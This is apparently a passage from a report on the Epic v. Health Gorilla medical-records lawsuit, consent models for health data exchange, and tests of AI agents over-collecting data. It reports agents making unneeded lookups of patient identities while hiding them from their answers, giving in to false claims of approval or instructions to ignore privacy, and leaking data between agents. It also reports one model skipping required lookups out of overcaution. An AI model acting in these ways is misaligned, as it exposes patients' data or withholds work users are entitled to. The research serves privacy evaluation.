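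The plaintiffs also allege that new companies replaced those that were exposed. The HIPAA Journal reports an example from the complaint, in which GuardDog's predecessor, Critical Care Nurse Consulting, stopped retrieving records after others raised concerns about its links to law firms. SelfRx, which the plaintiffs call a related organisation, then allegedly began retrieving large volumes of records.

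Several warning signs, rather than any single false request, seem to have exposed the alleged scheme. Epic noticed in autumn 2022 that law firms appeared to have patients' records, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Company admits it diverted private patient records to law firms*. The health system Mosaic told its patients in a *Website Substitute Notice* that Epic had acted on unusual trends in the exchange of records and on concerns from other customers, and that all of Health Gorilla's participants had claimed treatment as their purpose.

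According to the plaintiffs' account, summarised in TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, RavillaMed, which offers care for chronic conditions, obtained more than 17,000 patient records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October. It sent far fewer back. Its website had stock photographs and little information about how it treated anyone. This does not prove that RavillaMed had no patients, and a hospital that saw only its own share of the requests would have had even less reason to suspect it.

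### GuardDog's admission and its later statement

GuardDog settled on 13 March 2026 by agreeing to a stipulated judgment, which is a court judgment on terms the parties have negotiated. GuardDog admitted in it that it had planned to provide chronic care and remote monitoring but "that did not happen". Its business had instead been "requesting, reviewing, and summarizing medical records" and supplying them to law firms. It had obtained the records through Carequality by saying they were for treatment, and its predecessor had done the same since 2022. Epic attributes about 6,000 of the nearly 300,000 records to GuardDog.

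The court granted the injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reports that GuardDog is permanently barred from requesting records this way and must delete those it had obtained. The settlement involved no payment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). The admissions are strong evidence of what GuardDog did, but they came from a settlement rather than a trial and don't bind the other defendants.

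A week after the filing, GuardDog gave a different account of its purpose in a press release from Health Gorilla. Its co-owner, Justine Hanna, said the company had always believed its services were for treatment, "including when GuardDog sent records to law firms". She said the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations and that GuardDog understood it was helping to provide their treatment, whether or not they had hired a lawyer.

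The two accounts agree that GuardDog sent records to law firms but differ on whether the work counted as treatment. Hanna's reading is hard to reconcile with the admission that the planned care "did not happen". Her point about authorisations matters more, because patients who had signed them may have wanted their lawyers to have the records. But Carequality has a separate purpose for requests based on a patient's authorisation, which hospitals may decline. GuardDog labelled its requests as treatment instead, which gave hospitals no sign that they had a choice.

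### Health Gorilla's defence

Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, called the allegations "unfounded and wholly misleading" in a company statement (Health Gorilla, 2026). The company says it suspended the connections in question and began an investigation when it learned of the concerns. In February, it asked the court to dismiss the suit, which it describes as a governance dispute that belonged in the networks' own procedures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*.

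It also accuses Epic of using the suit against a competitor. Healthcare Dive quotes it as calling the case another example of "exclusionary actions that limit competition and restrict access to healthcare data". Epic has a commercial interest in who can retrieve records from its customers, which is a reason to examine Epic's claims carefully, but that interest doesn't account for GuardDog's admission.

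The central disagreement is over what Health Gorilla knew. GuardDog stated in the judgment that it believed Health Gorilla knew that GuardDog supplied records to law firms. Health Gorilla replies that GuardDog never claims to have told it of any use other than treatment. It cites 21 recorded meetings between July 2024 and November 2025 in which, it says, GuardDog consistently described its work as telehealth care. Both statements could be true if GuardDog talked about its law-firm clients and called the work treatment. The recordings might settle the question, but so far the public mainly has each side's description of them.

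Health Gorilla also says that it only provides the infrastructure and doesn't request, access or review patients' health information. Patients might well prefer an intermediary that can't read their records. But such an intermediary can judge a client's purpose only from what the client tells it and the pattern of the client's queries.

### The records that SelfRx says it never took

The plaintiffs had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records, over a third of the alleged total. Olsen (2026) reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that they dropped their claims against the company in June 2026. SelfRx's founder had signed a sworn declaration that the company requested records for only 21 patients. On its page about the case, Epic quotes the founder as adding, "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records."

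Epic still maintains that someone took the records using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. If both statements are right, hospitals answered requests that appeared to come from a listed company, but the company knew nothing about nearly all of them. The stated identity would have been as unreliable as the stated purpose. No court has tested the declaration, and the dismissal doesn't establish who sent the queries.

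### Where the case stands

Several hospitals have since searched their own files for evidence of treatment. Michigan Medicine reviewed requests in March 2026 and found some for which it "could not confirm a treatment-related reason". This does not establish that the stated reasons were false, but it shows that a hospital may be unable to verify a purpose after the event.

Patients have sued too. On 7 August 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a panel of federal judges, brought nine proposed class actions together before one judge in Florida, K. Michael Moore, who already had five of them. In its *Transfer Order* (2026), the panel said it intended to add Epic's suit, subject to the parties' objections. It listed factual questions still to be decided, including whether Health Gorilla knew what its customers intended, whether those customers obtained records for improper purposes,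 and who received the records. The Sequoia Project lists Epic's suit as pending.

Some of the patients are also suing Epic and the hospitals that released their records, alleging that they failed to protect the records. Trinity Health and Reid Health are therefore plaintiffs in one case and defendants in others. A hospital that relies on a false stated purpose can be sued for releasing the records, although no judge has yet ruled on whether these hospitals did enough to protect them.

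### The earlier dispute over Particle Health

Epic had made a similar complaint in 2024 about Particle Health, another company that connects clients to Carequality. It said some of Particle's customers might be claiming treatment as their purpose when they wanted records for something else. Carequality placed Particle under a corrective action plan and published a redacted version of its decision (Carequality, 2024).

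Particle then sued Epic, alleging that Epic had used its market power to crush competition in software for insurers. In September 2025 the judge dismissed five of the nine claims but let the main monopolisation claims continue, as Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) and Healthcare Dive reported. In the same ruling, the judge called Carequality's corrective plan "entirely reasonable", according to an Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*.

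A company's complaint about false purposes can be justified even if the company also wants to keep out competitors. Hospitals that use agents will face this problem if the vendor of the record-holding agent also sells a product that competes with the requesting agent. A refusal might protect the patient or the vendor's market share, and the requester would have trouble telling which.

### From purpose codes to agents

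If a rehabilitation clinic's agent requests the knee patient's chart from the hospital and gives treatment as the purpose, the hospital's agent can confirm that the clinic is in the directory, that it may use the mandatory code and that the patient's details match. None of these checks shows that the clinic is treating the patient. The hospital's only evidence of that is the code supplied by the clinic, which has the most to gain from getting the chart.

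Automatic response then removes the person who might doubt the claim. A records clerk might notice that nobody at the hospital had referred the patient to this clinic, and call to ask about it. This protection was limited, since a busy clerk could also release a chart to any clinic with a proper letterhead. Still, software that responds to every valid code removes even the chance of such a check, unless the hospital builds in a replacement.

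Even an honest intermediary can only confirm that the clinic exists and bills for care, and pass on what the clinic says about its purpose. If Health Gorilla's account is correct, it did this in good faith and GuardDog's clients still received the records. If the plaintiffs are correct, Health Gorilla was part of the problem, but the hospital would have received the same code in either case.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because the plaintiffs accuse the defendants of lying for money, and fraud requires an intention to deceive. An agent might send the wrong code because a developer set "treatment" as the default, and penalties aimed at dishonest companies may do little to prevent such errors. An agent's instructions and messages can be logged, so an investigator could find out why it sent a code without relying on anyone's memory. But the requester's organisation would hold those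 logs, and the hospital might need a court order to see them.

Agents could also make false claims harder to detect. The plaintiffs became suspicious partly because some companies sent back few records, and those they sent were junk. A language model can write a plausible note of a telehealth visit for every patient it asks about, at very little cost. The hospital's agent can ask every requester for the appointment date and compare it with the chart, which no hospital could afford to have staff do for every query. But the chart may contain nothing to contradict an invented appointment at another clinic. It's unclear which side would benefit more from using agents.

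The largest difference is that the requesters in these cases gave false purposes, whereas the insurer's agent in the knee case would give a true purpose when it asked for all 200 entries. The records would never turn up at a law firm, so nobody would become suspicious that way.

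## What does the record of health information exchanges show about consent?

A hospital that can't check why another organisation wants a chart could ask the patient. The patient knows whether a clinic is treating them, which hospitals couldn't confirm in the Health Gorilla dispute. Health information exchanges have relied on consent since the 2000s, with mixed results. Participation depends heavily on whether patients are included by default, so consent rates are weak evidence of what patients want. Patients have also usually agreed to sharing in general, without specifying how much of their record can be shared.

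### From no consent to granular consent

Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed 22 studies of shared records in emergency and other unplanned care. They describe opt-out, opt-in and hybrid systems. Some disclosures need no consent at all, and some systems let patients choose in much more detail, which makes five models:

- No consent: the law permits the disclosure whatever the patient thinks of it. HIPAA treats most disclosures for payment this way, including the knee evidence that the hospital sends to the insurer.
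- Opt-out: the exchange shares a patient's records unless the patient objects.
- Opt-in: the exchange shares nothing until the patient agrees.
- Consent to view: the exchange stores records by default, but a clinician must ask the patient before opening them. This is the hybrid, or two-step, model.
- Granular consent: the patient chooses which types of data to share, or with whom. The knee patient might let the insurer see X-rays but not psychiatric notes.

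Bowden and Coiera warn against confusing consent with access control, which determines who can open a record and what they must prove first. An opt-in exchange might let every clinician browse every record with little auditing. An opt-out exchange might log every access and require clinicians to prove their identity and their right to see each document. Patients would be safer in the second exchange, even though it includes their records by default.

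Which side starts the exchange also matters. In the Netherlands, a patient must opt in before an out-of-hours doctor can pull data from the family doctor's records through the National Exchange Point. A family doctor who sends a referral letter can presume consent unless the patient objects (Keuper, Hek and colleagues, 2025, *Determinants of consent for electronic health information exchange*). The doctor who writes the letter decides what goes into it. When a requester pulls data, nobody at the sending end decides what to share unless the exchange has a step for it.

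### How many patients take part

Suzumoto, Mori and Kuroda (2024), in *Health Care Worker Usage of Large-Scale Health Information Exchanges in Japan*, give consent rates for seven exchanges in 2022. Keuper and colleagues studied between 42 and 65 Dutch general practices each year from 2017 to 2019. The British figures come from the studies that Bowden and Coiera reviewed, all published by the end of 2014. The Australian figure comes from the Australian National Audit Office's 2019 audit of the national My Health Record system.

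| Exchange | Period | What happens if the patient does nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Japanese exchanges | 2022 | No sharing | 1.9% to 21.2% of residents took part |
| A seventh Japanese exchange | 2022 | Partial enrolment | 69.5% of residents took part |
| Dutch National Exchange Point | 2017–2019 | No sharing | 38% to 45% of patients consented |
| Scotland's emergency summary | Studies to 2014 | Storage, with consent to view | 0.03% opted out |
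| England's Summary Care Record | Studies to 2014 | Storage, with consent to view | 1.3% opted out |
| Australia's My Health Record | Early 2019 | Storage, open to the patient's care providers | 9.9% opted out |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Suzumoto and colleagues divided the number of connected patients by the area's population, so a resident whom nobody had asked counts the same as one who refused. They call the 69.5% rate "apparent" because that exchange automatically collects names, visit dates and insurance details from participating institutions, so that clinicians can find a patient's data in an emergency. The Dutch "no" also combines people who refused with people who never answered.

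### What the default does

Even so, the gap between the two defaults is too wide to be explained by measurement. Opt-in systems enrolled less than 50% of eligible people, and often less than 10%, while opt-out systems kept at least 90%.

In *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan*, Ito and Nakamura (2025) presented the same 2,000 people with opt-in and opt-out consent in an online survey in early 2024. For opt-in, 29.5% thought they would sign if a member of the administrative staff asked them, and 42.7% thought they would if a doctor asked. Under opt-out, the estimated consent rate was 95.0%.

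The 95% figure exaggerates how content people were. Ito and Nakamura counted everyone as consenting except the 5.0% who said they would move to another hospital and not return. Only 47.7% had no worries, while 29.1% had worries but would keep coming, and 17.4% had worries, would ask questions and might leave. The 95% is better read as the share who would put up with the exchange to keep their hospital. An easy opt-out form would test the default more fairly.

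In the two-step version, the hospital registers records by default, and a doctor who needs to see them asks the patient to sign. At this second step, 74.6% thought they would sign, up from 42.7%, and the share who didn't know fell from 41.4% to 15.8%. Ito and Nakamura estimate a rate of 68.5% for both steps together, and describe the model as acceptable to about 70%. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that people find it easier to decide when a doctor needs the data now.

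In the Dutch data, whether patients consented seems to depend more on their family doctor's practice than on anything about the patients themselves. Consent rates in 2019 ranged from 1.1% in one practice to 100% in another. Differences between practices accounted for 56% of the variation that year and for just over a quarter in the two years before. Practice size, type and software explained little of these differences. Keuper and colleagues suggest that staff beliefs and ways of communicating may explain more. Some practices probably asked nearly everyone for consent, while others hardly asked at all.

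Keuper and colleagues found that in all three years, people with chronic diseases or many kinds of prescription were somewhat less likely to consent, as were people over 65. They had expected sicker people to consent more often, because sicker people see more clinicians and have more to gain. These patients may also have more to lose from a leak, but the study didn't record reasons. Whatever the reasons, an opt-in exchange may be missing the records that clinicians would find most useful.

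Silence is just as hard to interpret under opt-out. In June 2018, a month before Australians could start opting out of My Health Record, only 16.5% knew they would have the choice. By February 2019, just after the opt-out period closed, 69.2% knew. So nearly a third of the public didn't know about a decision the government had already treated them as making. They could still cancel their records later, but not all of the 90.1% who ended up with a record had agreed to it in any ordinary sense.

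High enrolment doesn't guarantee much use either. In the year to March 2022, 93.5% of hospital doctors with accounts on the three Japanese exchanges with suitable data didn't look up a single patient. Those three included the exchange with 69.5% enrolment. Suzumoto and colleagues couldn't tell whether the doctors had no need for the data or expected to find none. A large store of records that few clinicians open serves data minimisation poorly, because every enrolled patient bears the risk of a leak.

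### What patients ask for

Patients often approve of sharing their records but still want to be asked. Simon, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Patients’ Attitudes Toward Electronic Health Information Exchange*, held focus groups in a rural part of Massachusetts that was about to launch an exchange. After reading a draft consent form, 55 of 62 participants said they would consent, but nearly all rejected a system that assumed their consent. As a result, regional policymakers, who had been considering opt-out, chose opt-in. The participants were better educated than their neighbours and had time to read and discuss the form, which few patients get at a reception desk.

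This is the clearest evidence that participation rates don't measure people's preferences. Nearly all of these people would have been counted as satisfied participants under opt-out, but many might have been counted as refusing under opt-in because a busy receptionist never asked them.

Patients' views on consent also depend on the type of illness and who receives the data. *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients With Somatic and Mental Health* (Fesl, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups held in Dresden in January 2024, one with seven patients who had physical illnesses and one with six who had mental illnesses. Neither group agreed on a consent model. The patients with physical illnesses attached a few general conditions to opt-out, while those with mental illnesses set stricter and more detailed ones. The patients with mental illnesses also worried more about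 stigma, particularly about employers learning their diagnoses. One of them could still imagine an opt-out like the one for organ donation.

Thirteen people are too few to represent German patients, but larger studies have found similar attitudes. The Sequoia Project's *Moving Towards Computable Consent* (2025) cites a US survey in which 89% of people wanted their doctors to exchange information electronically. It adds that people with mental and behavioural health conditions are likely to worry more about privacy. The systematic review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* includes a survey about sharing data for research, in which 85.5% would share their data with a hospital but only 38% with an insurance company. The Dresden patients with physical illnesses also wanted to be able to exclude health insurers, because they feared higher fees.

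The knee patient's insurer is therefore the sort of recipient that people trust least, and under HIPAA it usually doesn't need the patient's consent.

### Breaking the glass

Any system that lets patients block access to their records needs a procedure for patients who arrive unconscious and can't give consent. The usual procedure is an emergency override, known as "break the glass", which lets a clinician open a record without consent and logs the access for later review. All the British systems that Bowden and Coiera describe had such an override.

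Australian law allows the override when a provider reasonably believes that access is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. A serious threat to public health also qualifies. The override gives access to documents the patient has restricted with a code, but not to those they have hidden or deleted.

Healthcare staff have mostly used the emergency access function in Australia's My Health Record on records that patients had not restricted. The Australian National Audit Office counted 205 uses in March 2019, up from 80 in July 2018, and found that only 8.2% involved restricted records. It took this as a sign that providers needed more training. The agency running the system asked for an explanation of every use. Some organisations didn't reply, and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the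 agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of respondents said no such access had happened at their organisation that year. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Over 63% gave no reason that met the emergency test, although this seems to include the 31% who said their organisation didn't use the function. Others said the patient had agreed, which may be lawful but isn't an emergency. Only 5% gave no lawful reason at all, so deliberate abuse was probably uncommon, but the more serious problem is that most of these organisations wouldn't have noticed it.

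When an agent claims an emergency, it is stating a purpose, just as when it claims treatment, but the emergency claim gets it more access because it overrides the patient's own restrictions. An agent that fails to get a document by the normal route might try the emergency override next because the tool is available.

Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose that emergency requests include evidence in the form of readings from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and biometric proof of the patient's identity. The system works out the likely condition and releases only a brief with the entries relevant to it. In simulations, this removed most of the irrelevant entries and kept the essential ones. Nobody has shown that it works in a real emergency department, where a sensor might be missing or the condition unclear. Unlike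 the Australian override, though, the design limits how much of the record is released in an emergency.

### Granular control and its labels

Granular consent comes closest to data minimisation. *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)* describes it as letting patients choose which pieces of information to share, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result, with whom and for what purpose. Patients in earlier studies liked the idea, especially for sensitive data, but few of those studies used the patients' actual records.

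Few patients use such controls when they have them. By June 2019, Australians had set an access code on 27,215 records, or 0.1% of the total, and had restricted 3,862 individual documents. The other patients may not have minded who saw their records, but they may equally have been unaware of the settings, found them too much trouble or had nothing in the record yet.

Clinicians are less sure about letting patients choose which information to share. *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 1)* (Ivanova, Tang and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier studies found health professionals had mixed opinions or concerns about both the process and its effect on care. One risk is that a clinician misses something important, such as a knee patient's addiction treatment. That risk matters much less when the recipient is an insurer, because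 insurers don't treat patients.

Software can apply a patient's choice only if it can identify the entries the choice covers. HL7 maintains a set of codes for sensitive information, and *Physicians’ Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* compares those codes with doctors' own judgement. Patients have wanted to restrict categories including behavioural health, genetic and infectious diseases, reproductive health, disabilities and violence. They have also wanted to restrict demographics, diagnoses and drugs, and the full list, taken literally, covers most of a chart.

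Narrower labels don't fully separate the data, because one entry can mix data the insurer needs with data the patient has blocked. If a medication list names both the anti-inflammatory drugs and an antidepressant, the hospital's agent has to extract the relevant lines, and a label on the document isn't enough for that. Wales avoided part of this problem by obscuring certain sensitive fields in every patient's shared extract.

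### Consent that software can read

Computable consent is a patient's decision in a form that software can find, interpret and apply, which a hospital's agent can't easily do with a scanned signature. FAST, an HL7 programme for using FHIR on a large scale, is writing a US guide to computable consent. HL7's *Beyond the Consent Form* (2026) sets out what a system must do with each request. The system must find any consent that applies, check that it is still active, work out whether the transaction needs consent at all, and ask the patient if consent is needed and missing. Then it must combine the answer with privacy law and other policies and pass the result to the software that releases data.

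In another post about its guide, *Scalable Consent Management*, HL7 says that members of different networks will be able to learn which categories of data a patient has agreed to share and who may act for the patient, such as a carer. One useful addition would notify hospitals, insurers and apps whenever a patient grants, withdraws or replaces consent, so that a hospital's agent could stop relying on a permission the patient has withdrawn. In September 2026 HL7 was still finalising this function and planned to test it at that month's connectathon. The guide's working version has trial-use status and a maturity level of 1, near the bottom of HL7's scale.

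The guide standardises how systems exchange consent but does not specify what the consent must contain. A system could therefore comply fully while passing on a single permission to share everything with everyone.

Europe is moving towards opt-out. The European Health Data Space is an EU framework for access to electronic health data within and between member states. Keuper and colleagues describe its model for patient care as opt-out, though member states can choose an alternative and opt-in is allowed for certain types of data. People can separately opt out of secondary uses such as research. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but these rights apply only from later dates, so national rules still governed consent in 2026. The Netherlands has kept opt-in, apart from a temporary exception for suspected COVID-19 patients between 2020 and 2023. Germany passed a law in March 2024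 that made its electronic patient file opt-out. An agent that requests a chart from another EU country will have to find out which default applies there, and it may receive no record from one country when another would have released it.

### Whether data may flow, and how much

Suppose the knee patient signs a form that says, "I agree to share my records with my insurer." If the hospital's agent treats the signature as enough and sends the chart, excess disclosure is still 96%.

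Granular consent reduces excess disclosure slightly. If the patient excludes psychiatric notes, addiction treatment and reproductive health, the agent withholds 35 entries and can send 165. Of those, 157 are still unneeded, so excess disclosure falls by only one percentage point, to 95%. This protects the patient far more than the small drop suggests, because the withheld entries are the ones most likely to do harm. But the insurer still gets the vaccinations and the old wrist fracture, because patients exclude what they want to hide rather than everything the task doesn't need, as minimisation would require.

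Real exchanges have the same weakness. Six of the seven Japanese exchanges placed no limits on the types of data that authorised staff could view. In Muslim and Grégoire's framework, a consent rule consists of a clinician, a record or episode of care, and "permit" or "deny". It has no field for purpose, so it can't limit access to what a particular decision requires. Denmark's national database of general practice records was authorised to collect only a small set of important data. In November 2014 it was found to hold much more, and the authorities immediately suspended the system, which covered 4.9 million patients. Evidently nobody had been enforcing the limit on what it could collect.

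Consent can even increase the amount of data shared, because HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard does not apply to disclosures that a patient has authorised in writing. If an insurer's agent asked the patient to authorise release of the complete chart and the patient signed, the hospital would no longer have to send only what the decision needs. The patient would have little reason to refuse, since refusing might delay the operation.

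Limits worked better when people designed the system around a task. Scotland's emergency summary contained little more than basic personal details, medicines and bad reactions to them, because those are what an emergency doctor needs first. Over 81% of clinicians in a survey rated it helpful or very helpful, and they reported that it changed their treatment in 20% of uses. Only 0.03% of patients opted out. It's impossible to say how much of that was due to the short list of contents rather than the opt-out default or the earlier public consultation. But the patients who didn't opt out had accepted a short summary rather than a full chart. A protocol that limited insurers to eight listed items for a knee operation would apply the same idea.

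Australian law restricts what My Health Record data can be used for. Since December 2018, it has penalised using the data to decide whether a person's insurance covers a particular event. The knee patient's insurer wants to make that kind of decision, so it would have to get its evidence from the surgeon instead.

### Could the patient's own agent answer?

One proposal is to give each patient an agent that answers requests on the patient's behalf. The insurer's agent would ask the patient's agent for the knee evidence, and the hospital would release only what the patient's agent approved.

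The idea has advantages. It would replace one broad signature with decisions about particular requests, and the Japanese survey suggests that people are more willing to agree when the need is immediate. A 2015 US survey, summarised in the systematic review above, randomly assigned people to different consent models for a research project. Of those offered a choice study by study, 72% were willing to share, compared with 64% of those asked for one broad consent. A participant in the Dresden group of patients with mental illnesses described a very similar process, in which the doctor shows what he wants to open and the patient enters a PIN.

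A patient's agent could also catch some false claims of treatment. If a clinic the patient has never heard of asks for the chart, the patient can say so at once, while the hospital has only the clinic's code to judge by. Hospitals had no such check when GuardDog requested records, although patients who had signed authorisations for GuardDog might have approved the requests anyway.

The main objection is consent fatigue, the tendency of people who face too many requests to approve them without reading. Most exchanges asked each patient only once, so their evidence on this is indirect, but some of it is discouraging. A few participants in Massachusetts said they would sign the form without reading it carefully, and several men at a restaurant session filled in the drafts thinking they were the official documents. Some patients in Dresden feared they couldn't cope with so much information about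 their own health. If people give a single form this little attention, they are unlikely to study the twentieth request from an insurer. But none of these people had an agent to turn a request into one plain question, and nobody knows how much that would help.

The agent would have to settle most requests itself under standing instructions to spare the patient from deciding each one. Patients are not good at writing such rules. Muslim and Grégoire give the example of a patient who blocks a department to keep out external specialists, but fails because the rule doesn't match how the system describes those specialists. Language models can turn a patient's ordinary words into formal rules, but they can also misread those words or follow text supplied by an attacker. Muslim and Grégoire propose checking every new rule for conflicts with existing ones before it takes effect. This would catch contradictions,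 but not a consistent rule that differs from what the patient meant.

Even an agent that obeyed the patient perfectly would not know which records the insurer needs. The patient may care a great deal about keeping the psychiatric notes private but not know whether the insurer needs the record of the steroid injection. The insurer's coverage policy determines that. A cautious patient's agent might withhold the injection record, and the patient could lose the operation as a result, while an anxious patient might tell the agent to send everything.

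The patient's agent is therefore well suited to confirming that a clinic is treating the patient, applying the patient's exclusions, and asking the patient about requests that conflict with those exclusions, but it is a poor judge of how much evidence an insurer needs. For the knee operation, the hospital's agent could compare the request with the agreed list and refuse the 192 entries not on it before anyone contacted the patient. The patient would then have at most one question to answer, about the remaining eight entries, and would be reasonably likely to read it.

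## How often do agents ask for or share more than a task needs?

A list of eight entries protects the knee patient only if the agents on both sides keep to it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents often fetched or passed on more than they needed, even when no one was attacking them. The rates ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the wording of the request and what the researchers counted as too much.

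An agent can fetch data the task doesn't need, as when the hospital's agent opens all 200 entries to find eight. It can also send unneeded data to another agent or a tool, or reveal it in its final answer. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent that opens the whole chart but sends only the right eight entries has an excess disclosure of 0%, because that measure counts only released items.

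### Looking up identities that a task doesn't need

The most detailed evidence on medical records comes from *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026), which reports 374,000 trials run with five models in May and June 2026. Each trial gave a model one of nine tasks and the record of one of 100 synthetic patients. Five tasks needed clinical reasoning: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four asked for an identifier, such as the patient's record number.

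The model had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without names or dates. The third returned ten identifying fields, including the patient's name, address and social security number, and its description restricted it to tasks that explicitly required such data. Lee and colleagues decided in advance, from clinical guidelines and the tool descriptions, which tasks needed the identity tool. They counted any call to it during a clinical-reasoning task as unnecessary. This test is stricter than HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, and they present it as a rule a hospital could impose on its agents.

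Each patient's identifiers were replaced with unique false values so that the data could be traced. The model chose its tools, then wrote an answer from what they returned. Software searched the answer for the false values. If the model had called the identity tool but none of the values appeared in the answer, the trial counted as "silent access".

The trials also varied the instructions. One policy told the model to gather everything, one set no limits, one allowed access to identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest imitated a hospital policy based on the minimum-necessary standard. One of the seven versions of the user's request was plain. In the others, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy constraints, told it to open the full record first, or claimed that a new protocol had approved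 every tool call. This pressure all came from the user rather than from text planted in a record.

These are the results for the clinical-reasoning tasks, leaving out the policy that told models to gather everything:

| Model | Unneeded identity lookup | Lookup that the answer didn't show | Lookup that the answer showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
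| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages for the first three models depend heavily on pressure from the user. These models looked up identities in 43% to 76% of trials when the user claimed that every call had approval, but in only 0.3% to 1.3% when the user made a plain request. An ordinary question from a clinician would therefore rarely lead to such lookups, but an unsupported claim of approval worked on these models much as a false treatment code did on the health networks.

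The strictest policy cut unneeded lookups to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials for the same three models. In 48% to 93% of the remaining lookups, the answer contained no identifier.

Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up an identity unnecessarily, but it was sometimes too cautious. When the policy allowed access only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that the identifier tasks required. In the knee case, that kind of error would be a shortfall.

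### Why a clean answer proves little

A model answering a question about kidney function can look up a social security number and leave it out of the answer. An auditor who reads only the answer can't detect the lookup. The auditor has to check the log of tool calls and know whether the task needed each call.

The extra lookups didn't seem to make the answers better. An automated grader scored answers on a four-point scale, and the average scores with and without an identity lookup did not clearly differ for any of the three models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the results ruled out an average gain of more than 0.15 points. The comparison was not randomised, and a second grader agreed with the first only moderately well, but the results don't support the idea that agents fetch identities because doing so helps them with the task.

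Lee and colleagues also nearly eliminated DeepSeek's silent access by checking each call before it ran. They gave the checker the same rule they had used to label the tasks, so a hospital without such a clear rule should expect a smaller reduction.

### Fetching related records

Identifiers are a fairly easy case because the tool's description marked them as restricted. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to work out the limits from the user's request. The researchers wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including health care and banking, with six tools in each area. For each request, they identified the smallest set of tools that could answer it as literally worded.

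All seven models called more tools than necessary, from an average of 1.18 times as many (DeepSeek-v3) to 2.39 times as many (DeepSeek-v4-Pro). Half of the extra calls explored data closely related to the request. For example, when a patient asks about their next appointment, an agent might also retrieve medication lists and laboratory results.

People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was precise, they judged 93.3% unwanted and none wanted. The literal standard is therefore harsh on an assistant that anticipates a vague user's next question, but it suits an insurer's agent with a specific decision to make.

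### Sending too much to tools

When an agent calls a tool that another company runs, whatever it puts in the call leaves the organisation. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks involving weather, calendars, searches, email and maps. In one of their illustrations, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the city would have been enough.

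In an August 2026 study, 81.5% of GPT-4o's tool calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item under ordinary instructions, as did 87.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 81.0% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Instructions to minimise personal data, with examples, reduced the rates to 36.0%, 50.0% and 76.2% respectively. All three models were old by the time the study was published.

The figures count any call with even one unneeded item, so they make the models look less selective than they were. By default, the models sent between 35% and 41% of the unneeded items they could have sent. Li and Xu also chose tasks full of personal information and decided themselves what was necessary. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count "Couples Counseling" as an unnecessary title for a calendar event, but a user might want the calendar to show what the appointment is.

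ToolMinimize is software that rewrites a call before it is sent, for instance by replacing the hospital's address with "New York, NY". In 307 calls by live models, it cut the researchers' privacy-cost score by 81% to 92%, although the score excludes sensitive items that the software failed to detect. When the researchers ran 20 rewritten tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that failed because the software had removed an address they needed.

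### Messages between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examines leaks inside multi-agent systems. It identifies seven channels through which data can escape: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. Its main results cover final answers, messages and memory.

The study used 1,000 scenarios, 250 of them in health care. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Each of five models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated to a second agent. A run counted as a leak if at least one unneeded field appeared in a channel. The experiments ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

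Final answers leaked in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of two-agent runs. However, in the two-agent runs, messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of two-agent runs leaked through at least one of these three channels.

| Model, in two-agent runs | Leak in final answer | Leak in messages | Clean answer, leak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
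| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
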